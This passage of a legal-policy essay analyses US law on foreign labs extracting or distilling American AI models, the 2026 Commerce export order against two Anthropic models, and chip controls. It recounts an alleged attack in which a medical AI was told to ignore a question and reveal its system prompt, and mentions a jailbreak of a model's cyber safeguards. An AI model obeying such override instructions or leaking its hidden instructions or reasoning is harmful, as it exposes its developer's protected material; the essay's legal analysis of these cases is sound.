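*Compulife v. Newman* offers a way around this. Compulife ran a database of life-insurance quotes that people could look up for free, and a competitor used a bot to copy millions of them for its own service. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, said that looking up quotes by hand would rarely be improper but that using a bot to take an "otherwise infeasible amount of data" might be, according to Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets Threatened by High-Tech Corporate Espionage* (2020). In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the competitor was liable, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade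 Secret*.

An AI company could argue that a million answers together reveal a trade secret even if no single answer does. The comparison with Compulife is imperfect, because Compulife's competitor took a large part of an existing database, while a model writes new answers on request and a million is a tiny fraction of what it could write. The company would also have to tell the court what the secret was, and "our model's ability to write good code" is probably too vague.

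Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. The company doesn't sell it and works to conceal it, so an extractor who tricks the model into revealing it gets something ordinary customers don't. Toner also suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI answers medical questions, brought a similar claim against Pathway Medical in February 2025. The claim concerned OpenEvidence's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had asked the model about a drug's side effects, then told it to ignore that question and reveal its system prompt. It alleged dozens of such attacks and the use of stolen credentials, and also sued for computer fraud, breach of contract and unfair competition.

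The court never decided whether this was theft or clever questioning, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled with a third competitor, Veracity Health, which left only the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). *Will AI Upend IP* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) says the Pathway case left open what a user can "readily ascertain" from a model by proper means. It notes that courts usually give a product's visible features much less protection than its hidden workings, which favours a claim over a model's concealed reasoning and counts against one over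 its ordinary answers.

Even a company with a valid trade secret would have to show that the defendant acquired or used it. A judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI because xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced its former employees to take anything or received what they took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would next have faced the problem of proving that OpenAI used the secrets. The Beijing lab's weights wouldn't contain a readable list of the answers the lab trained on, so the best evidence would be its own training records.

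### Copyright in the answers

Copyright would be the most powerful claim because, unlike a contract, it binds people who never agreed to any terms. The company could sue the lab directly, even if someone else had held the accounts.

An AI company probably owns no copyright in its model's answers. The US Copyright Office stated in 2023 that it won't register work that a machine produces without creative input from a human author, and that prompting alone often isn't enough. A user who contributed original writing or code is more likely than the company to own part of an answer. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it might have to the user. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, do so only if the user complies with the terms, but that condition achieves little if Anthropic had no rights to begin with.

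The lab's second defence would be fair use. AI companies argue that training is fair use because it turns existing works into something new, and the lab could say the same about its own training. A court might be less sympathetic when the new model competes with the original, but the American company would have to argue against the position it takes in other lawsuits.

A separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Anthropic's encryption of Claude's reasoning is a technical lock, but the text it protects probably has no copyright, so a claim under this law would be difficult.

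### Wire fraud

Prosecutors could also bring wire fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements, using electronic communications that cross state or national borders. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials to reach American AI services may qualify, and that related payments could amount to money laundering.

The false names in the Beijing example fit this law more easily than the CFAA, because deception is the core of the offence. It would matter little that the AI company received some payment. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions of people who had lied to win a contract, without requiring proof that they meant to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the false names mattered to the company's decision to provide service,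 and the company's published list of supported countries would help them do so. They would also have to show that access to a model is "property" under the statute, which is less certain because the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat every valuable interest as property.

The lab's staff could be guilty too if they knew about the false names and helped plan the scheme. Convicting them would be harder, because the United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China. It has one with Singapore, so the reseller's operators run a greater risk of conviction.

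A company can't sue for wire fraud alone. It can cite repeated acts of wire fraud in a civil racketeering suit, but these suits are complicated and require proof of a wider pattern of crime.

### Suing a defendant in China

An American court needs jurisdiction over the defendant before it can decide these claims. Terms of service often name the court that will hear disputes, which gives that court jurisdiction over the reseller that agreed to them. The lab didn't agree to the terms, so the company would have to show that the lab deliberately directed its conduct at the United States. Knowingly sending a million prompts to an American company is good evidence of that, although the lab might reply that it dealt only with a business in Singapore.

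The company must then formally deliver the lawsuit to the defendant, a step called service. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, under which documents go through a central government office. China doesn't allow private parties abroad to serve defendants there by post, and the official route can take many months. Some American judges permit service by email, while others think the treaty rules it out when the defendant's address in China is known. A defendant with an American subsidiary may be easier to serve.

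If the lab never responds, the court can enter a default judgment ordering it to pay the company. That judgment could be hard to collect, because the lab's money would probably be in China.

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that American courts would do the same for a Chinese one. A court in Wuhan did so in 2017, and others have since. Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2021 made reciprocity easier to prove, but it doesn't cover intellectual-property or unfair-competition judgments. It also lets courts refuse damages that go well beyond the actual loss. A judgment for unpaid fees therefore has a better chance of being enforced than one for stolen trade secrets.

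Chinese law also lets a court refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that would harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. China's Ministry of Commerce has publicly rejected the accusations, so a Chinese judge would need unusual independence to order a leading Chinese AI lab to pay an American competitor.

Arbitration could help with this problem because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. But it depends on an agreement to arbitrate, so it would mostly help against a lab that had opened its own accounts.

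A company with business outside China has much more reason to obey a court judgment than a lab that earns nearly all its money in China. Motorola sued Hytera, a radio maker in Shenzhen, for stealing trade secrets. In April 2024 a federal judge in Chicago ordered Hytera to stop selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day for pursuing a related case in China. Hytera, which had foreign customers to lose, moved to withdraw the Chinese case soon afterwards. Alibaba also has foreign customers, and its shares trade in New York.

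Even that kind of lab may depend on American companies to distribute its models. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms. An injunction that stopped them from offering a lab's model would hurt the lab, but a court would have to accept that the whole model was a product of the unlawful conduct. The injunction would be a drastic remedy if the million answers were a small part of the training data.

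Resellers are the more realistic targets. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers used the models to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case to show how limited enforcement can be, since such businesses can close and reopen under another company's name. The case is also easier than the Beijing example, because stealing credentials is much closer to ordinary hacking than opening an account under a false name.

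### Why no lab has sued, and what a suit would expose

The labs have preferred to take their evidence to the government. Anthropic sent its accusation against Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). That committee oversees export controls and sanctions. OpenAI has also publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

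Some Chinese commentary has confused accusing a company with suing it. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, says that Anthropic is using litigation to protect its monopoly, but he was responding to Anthropic's letter to the senators, not to a lawsuit.

Weak claims and doubts about collecting damages probably explain most of this reluctance. Another reason is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. An American lab would have to show how it linked fraudulent accounts to a particular company. That could mean disclosing detection methods it has withheld from its public reports, along with records of innocent customers whose prompts passed through the same reseller. A judge can restrict sensitive documents to the lawyers, but a Chinese competitor's lawyers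 would still see them, and a trial might make some of them public.

The defendant could also demand records showing what the American lab trained on and whether it had distilled other companies' models, if the judge agreed that they were relevant to the defence. Music publishers and authors would probably search any public filings for evidence of copyright infringement.

The American lab might get little in return. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. American judges can order them to produce it anyway and can penalise a refusal, for example by telling the jury to assume the missing records were damaging. A Chinese lab with few assets abroad could decide to accept the penalty, and the American lab would never see the training records it needed.

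## Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

Export law would spare an American AI company most of the trouble of suing, because the government enforces it, doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, and can require a licence before a foreign lab sends its first prompt. But it applies only to exports, and a customer in Shanghai who uses Claude never receives the model. The Commerce Department first treated remote use as an export in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

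### What has to leave the country

Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen asks Claude, running on a server in Virginia, to fix a program, and Claude sends back corrected code. Whether Anthropic needed an export licence depends first on what, if anything, it exported.

The model is the obvious candidate for what is being exported. The EAR defines "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and the model's weights fit that definition well. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the weights stay on the server in Virginia, so Anthropic hasn't sent them anywhere.

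The model's answer to a user abroad does leave the country. Corrected code might well count as software under the EAR, and a detailed explanation of how to make a missile part might count as technology. Anthropic would probably need a licence to export the missile explanation, but generally not ordinary code, because most items subject to the EAR can go abroad without one. Anthropic may therefore make thousands of lawful exports a day. The dispute is about whether giving someone access to the model exports the model itself.

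The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of such information.

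Much depends on the word "reveals". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one. A foreign visitor who watches a factory machine stamp out parts doesn't learn how to build the machine, though she might if she studied the drawings. Someone who uses Claude is more like the visitor watching the machine, because they see what the model produces but not its weights, design or code.

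The last step is to identify the recipient. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as refugees. The term also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing controlled drawings to a French student in Boston is treated like sending them to France. Extraction makes the recipient harder to identify, because the account holder may be a reseller in Singapore while the real recipient is a lab in Beijing.

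### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has never published a rule on AI models that people use over the internet. The closest guidance is three advisory opinions that answer companies' questions about cloud computing.

The first inquiry came from a company involved in renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service wasn't subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider didn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer exported the results of a calculation, the provider generally wouldn't be the exporter.

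Under the opinion, a provider that sent customers non-public software or instructions for using the service could still be exporting. Americans also needed a licence to provide services they knew would directly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work, even if they exported nothing.

In January 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company could let a foreign national employee maintain its servers without this being a deemed export of the customers' files stored on them, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Giving that employee access to other controlled technology could still require a licence. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the first two opinions covered a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on users, not providers.

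The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to an AI company's API. It concerns an online store whose customers used programs on the store's servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sent data to an American server and received processed data back. Even a foreign government could use certain restricted encryption software this way without a licence. Claude's users also send text to a server and get text back, so on this reasoning Anthropic doesn't export Claude to them.

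BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". It may therefore be able to regulate an individual answer from a model, since the answer could explain how to build a controlled item even if the model's weights stay in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page still lists all three opinions, and companies have relied on them for years. However, they don't guarantee the same treatment for AI, because BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The 2009 provider couldn't see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic monitors how people use its model, and the model itself writes the answers. A court could reasonably find these differences important, but it would first have to explain how a user receives a model that never leaves the server.

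### Extraction and the object-code comparison

According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. If a lab can use enough of a model's answers to train another with similar skills, letting it query the model might have nearly the same effect as handing over the original.

Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with ordinary software, that access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because the model could be distilled. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but explicitly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from object code to something like the source.

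If anything, the comparison favors Commerce, because a person with the object code has the whole program, while an extractor has neither the program nor the weights. But the exclusion applies only to people in the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so the comparison doesn't settle the case of a lab in Beijing. The 2014 opinion is more useful for that case, because BIS decided that a foreign user of software on an American server hadn't received the software.

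The extraction argument is also too broad if it applies to every user. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe doesn't learn how Claude works, even if a lab could learn something from ten million other questions. Commerce would have a better case against a particular campaign, such as the one in which Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning on software engineering. It would still have to show that the collected answers revealed technology. A million solved coding problems contain a lot of useful information about coding but much less about how Anthropic built Claude.

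### The control on model weights

BIS once wrote export controls specifically for AI models, but they covered only the models' weights. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List, where each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The rule also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

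The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant for the most powerful models. It left out models whose weights were already public. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain weights after they are published.

4E091 would have applied to a lab that stole Claude's weights or an employee who emailed them abroad, but not to a lab that extracted Claude's capabilities through an API, because that lab would never have obtained the weights.

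The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe the rule as rescinded by the time of the June 2026 order, but its text was still in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of that text, including 4E091, in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and otherwise dealt mainly with chips.

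The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. Sending them abroad is still an export, but a company needs a licence only if another rule applies, for example because the recipient is on the Entity List. This contrasts oddly with June 2026, when Commerce demanded a licence for people who would never receive the weights.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards meant to stop attackers from using its skill at finding software flaws. A related model, Mythos 5, gave selected organisations access to greater cyber capabilities. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told officials that a researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

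On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement explicitly covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners in the United States. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

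The directive to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. BIS can send one without first publishing a rule. It has used such letters fairly often to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, and has sometimes followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering allied governments, foreign cybersecurity companies and Anthropic's own researchers in the United States on work visas.

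Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He did not give extraction as a reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were also worried that a China-linked group that had accessed Mythos might distil it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

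The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak was a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Outsiders couldn't determine which side was right because the government didn't publish its technical evidence.

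Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Lutnick let Anthropic give its own foreign employees, and a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 without a licence. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and customers regained access on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to issue the order.

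### The case for and against Commerce

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and each has its own problems.

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Congress explicitly allowed the department to do this by informing a particular person that they need a licence, which supports the use of a letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

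However, the power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (LegalFix). That subsection requires an interagency process to identify the technology, including public notice and comment. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

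According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but this one relied on a power that Congress had tied to an interagency process. Kessler, as reported, did not explain how Fable and Mythos had become "identified" technology without that process.

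Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence agencies in certain countries will use them. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, plus a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS presumes it will deny these licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, so applying for one for each foreign customer would have been a poor way for Anthropic to regain its business.

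The worldwide scope is hard to reconcile with a list of countries, though there is a reasonable argument for going beyond the list. A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to sign up from Beijing under his own name, and Chinese labs have already used Claude through accounts that appeared to belong to customers elsewhere. A licence requirement for users in China alone would mostly have repeated Anthropic's existing ban. Because users can hide where they are, some controls are justified in places such as Singapore, but this is a much weaker reason to stop a Canadian employee in San Francisco from working on the model.

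The regulation also defines military-intelligence use quite narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of an intelligence agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern in Fable and Mythos's reported hacking abilities. Commerce would still have to connect those abilities to the items the definition covers.

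Both grounds also depend on an export. The best argument that there is one comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and concerns the model's answers rather than access to it. If an answer from Fable contained instructions for using controlled equipment or software in a cyberattack, the answer might itself be technology. Commerce could then defend a complete ban as a precaution if it could show that Anthropic's safeguards wouldn't stop such answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but thinks the case for a ban this broad depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

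The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop or use. Answers a model hasn't generated yet also look like the "potential access" that BIS has said isn't a release.

The argument about dangerous answers would do little against extraction in any case, because the labs mostly wanted ordinary coding, reasoning and grading. Such answers can be valuable for training a rival model without containing anything that needs an export licence.

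Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exemption for published software and technology. This defence seems weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers material published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic has never released the weights, refuses customers in China and forbids resale. The limits it uses to keep extractors out would make it harder to argue that it had published the model.

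Commerce could have avoided the export question by regulating what Americans do. In 2021, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule controlling Americans' activities connected with foreign military-intelligence services, as Congress had instructed. Like the weapons rule that BIS mentioned in 2009, it can apply to a service even if nothing crosses a border. Commerce could use it to stop an AI company from knowingly helping Chinese military intelligence, but the rule wouldn't justify cutting off every foreigner.

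BIS would probably ask a court to defer to its reading of its own regulations. The Supreme Court limited that deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), especially when an agency unexpectedly changes a settled interpretation. Three advisory opinions that support the opposite reading would make BIS's argument harder, although judges tend to be cautious about overruling officials on national security. Commerce has a strong claim to regulate exports of weights and a plausible claim to regulate certain dangerous answers, but its claim that all access to a model is an export seems weak under the current rules.

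### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only publicly known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA.

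The focus on exceeding powers made sense because Legion couldn't simply argue that the order was unreasonable or badly explained. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law.

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict. That argument has limited force against an order based on a different statute. It would matter more if a future administration used sanctions law to restrict access to AI models.

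Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Legion might have argued that the case should continue because Commerce could issue the same order again, but a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay for more litigation.

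Anthropic had the strongest interest in a ruling because the order applied directly to its models, but it complied and negotiated instead of seeking one, while publicly objecting to the process. This shows how Commerce can use a legally doubtful power effectively. A company that defies an is-informed letter risks criminal penalties if it is wrong about the law, and if it complies, it may be able to resume business before a court can decide.

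According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that AI developers were now aware of the bureau's power to restrict who gets their models. He was discussing developers that don't use a June executive order's voluntary process for showing the government new models before release.

### Routes to a firmer rule

BIS could start by defining which models to control. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items the government may want to add to the control list. BIS used it in 2020 for software that helps neural networks find objects in satellite images. For AI models, BIS could publish a test based on cyber capabilities and apply it to every developer, so that Anthropic and OpenAI would know in advance whether a new model needed a licence.

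Hoefer explains that under such a test, the government could control only models that give an adversary something it can't already get, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic relied on the narrower approach when it defended Fable by arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. A test based on ability alone would be easier to administer and would cover many more models.

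A 0Y521 listing would settle whether a model is a controlled item, but not whether using it over the internet is an export. BIS could rewrite its definition of release to include remote use. But Congress defined exports in the statute in much the same terms of transmission and release, so a company could challenge the new definition too, on the grounds that it exceeds the statute.

Congress could remove most of that doubt by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would do this for controlled items. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips also supports Mayer Brown's reading, since it requires a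 licence to export the chips to certain data centres and doesn't treat a customer's remote use as the export.

### Putting country limits into law

The June order might look like a legal version of the limits that Anthropic already imposed, but it sorted people very differently.

| User | Anthropic's own rules | The 12 June order |
|---|---|---|
| French citizen working for a French company in Paris | Allowed | Licence required |
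| Indian engineer on a work visa at an American company | Allowed | Licence required |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residency, working for an American company in Ohio | Allowed | No licence required |
| Delaware company owned by a Shenzhen parent | Barred | No licence for the company itself, but its foreign staff would need one |
| Lab in Beijing | Barred | Licence required |

Under the EAR, a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is American because it was incorporated in the United States. The Chinese parent could therefore have kept access to Fable through the subsidiary if the subsidiary used only American staff. Anthropic's ownership rule prevents this. A law meant to stop extraction would need a similar test of ownership and control, rather than one based mainly on nationality.

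The order also did not cover the models that the labs were using. It closed the two newest models, Fable and Mythos, to the whole world, but a lab could still collect answers from Opus. Anthropic later reported huge campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot between May and July, and only one extraction case that involved Fable or Mythos.

One advantage of a general law over company policy is that it could bind every American provider at once. The June letter applied only to Anthropic, so foreign customers who lost Fable could still use GPT-5.5.

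Checking users would remain difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With several months' notice, Anthropic could have asked far more users for identity documents and kept the models available to those who passed, which would have been much better for honest customers than a worldwide shutdown. But a reseller with a real Singaporean passport could still have forwarded prompts for a lab in Beijing.

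The law would also have to say who is responsible when a reseller lies. An export licence requirement would fall mainly on the AI company, as the exporter. BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, so a company deceived by extractors could face a fine for exporting its model to them. It might also hesitate to report extraction to the government, since the report would be evidence of its own violations.

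Congress or BIS could avoid this by penalising only providers that knew, or had strong reason to know, that they were serving a prohibited lab. BIS already applies a knowledge test to some exports and to the weapons-related services it discussed in 2009. Under that test, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A provider couldn't ignore 300 accounts that shared five payment cards and sent the same prompts, but it wouldn't be punished for missing a well-disguised reseller.

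## Chip controls, rented computing and the value of extraction

A lab that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. BIS has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. How much these restrictions hinder such a lab depends on how much extraction reduces the number of chips it needs.

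### What extracted answers can replace

Much of the data developers now train on is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or cleaned it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that synthetic data is arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. Producing it takes a lot of computing power. The Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, plus cloud credits, because it had no equivalent computing resources of its own.

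A Chinese lab that has money but is short of chips can pay for API access and use an American company's chips for this work. Lambert considers this one of the few ways such a lab can get more computing power. It is also much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

The amount of computing power a lab borrows this way seems fairly modest, though. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Suppose that Claude wrote 10,000 tokens in each exchange and that one chip can write 1,000 tokens a second across all the requests it is handling. Alibaba was then using about this many chips:

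(3,000,000 × 10,000) ÷ (1,000 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 350

Both assumptions are rough, but a company of Alibaba's size could afford the chips even if the true figure is five times higher. It couldn't get chips running Claude elsewhere, though, and to produce equally good answers on its own hardware, it would already have needed a model as good as Claude.

Extraction probably saves more on research than on raw computing. A developer normally trains many small models to find out which data and methods work, and many of these trials produce nothing useful. Good answers from a stronger model let the developer skip some of them. Lambert says the gains can be massive when a developer has not yet built its own training process for a skill.

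Labs most clearly still need their own chips for reinforcement learning. The model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem, so another model's attempts can't replace them, and Lambert notes that generating attempts takes most of the computing. DeepSeek could send its model's attempts to Claude for grading, but its own chips had to produce them first. The best models now depend heavily on this training, so extraction is less of a shortcut than it was when imitating a stronger model's answers was most of the work.

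### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). It found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Some Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material.

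Several of the papers describe the method in detail. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They scored and improved this material, then trained small versions of Qwen on it. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and the same Shanghai university described another use in February 2026. It had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and those plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

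This evidence is useful because it comes from Chinese sources and other researchers can read the papers. But the projects were small, and the researchers openly named the American models they used. The papers are therefore better evidence that the technique is common in China than that any particular lab secretly ran thousands of accounts under false names.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Once an American model has solved a hard problem, a Chinese team can train on the solution as often as it likes. Distillation can also put selected skills into a smaller model, which needs fewer chips to run. Over the life of a popular model, this could save more computing power than was saved in training.

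Beijing is interested in these smaller models. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### From exchanges to training tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. To convert one into the other, Lambert assumed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for long coding tasks. The 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure then come to:

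16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

16 million × 25,000 = 400 billion tokens

For comparison, DeepSeek has said it pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table also includes a case in which a typical exchange held only 1,000 tokens, about the length of a two-page answer. It shows the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report under the same assumptions.

| Tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | Share of V3's pre-training | 190 million exchanges | Share of V3's pre-training |
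|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.1% | 190 billion | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | 1.9 trillion | 13% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | 4.75 trillion | 32% |

The higher figures probably overstate the amount of training data. Coding tools resend the conversation with every message, so a count of all the tokens in a 30-step session includes the first step 30 times. Labs also used many exchanges for grading, cleaning data and answering their own customers. In their September advisory, the US security agencies referred only to "billions of tokens", which fits the low estimates better, though the phrase is vague.

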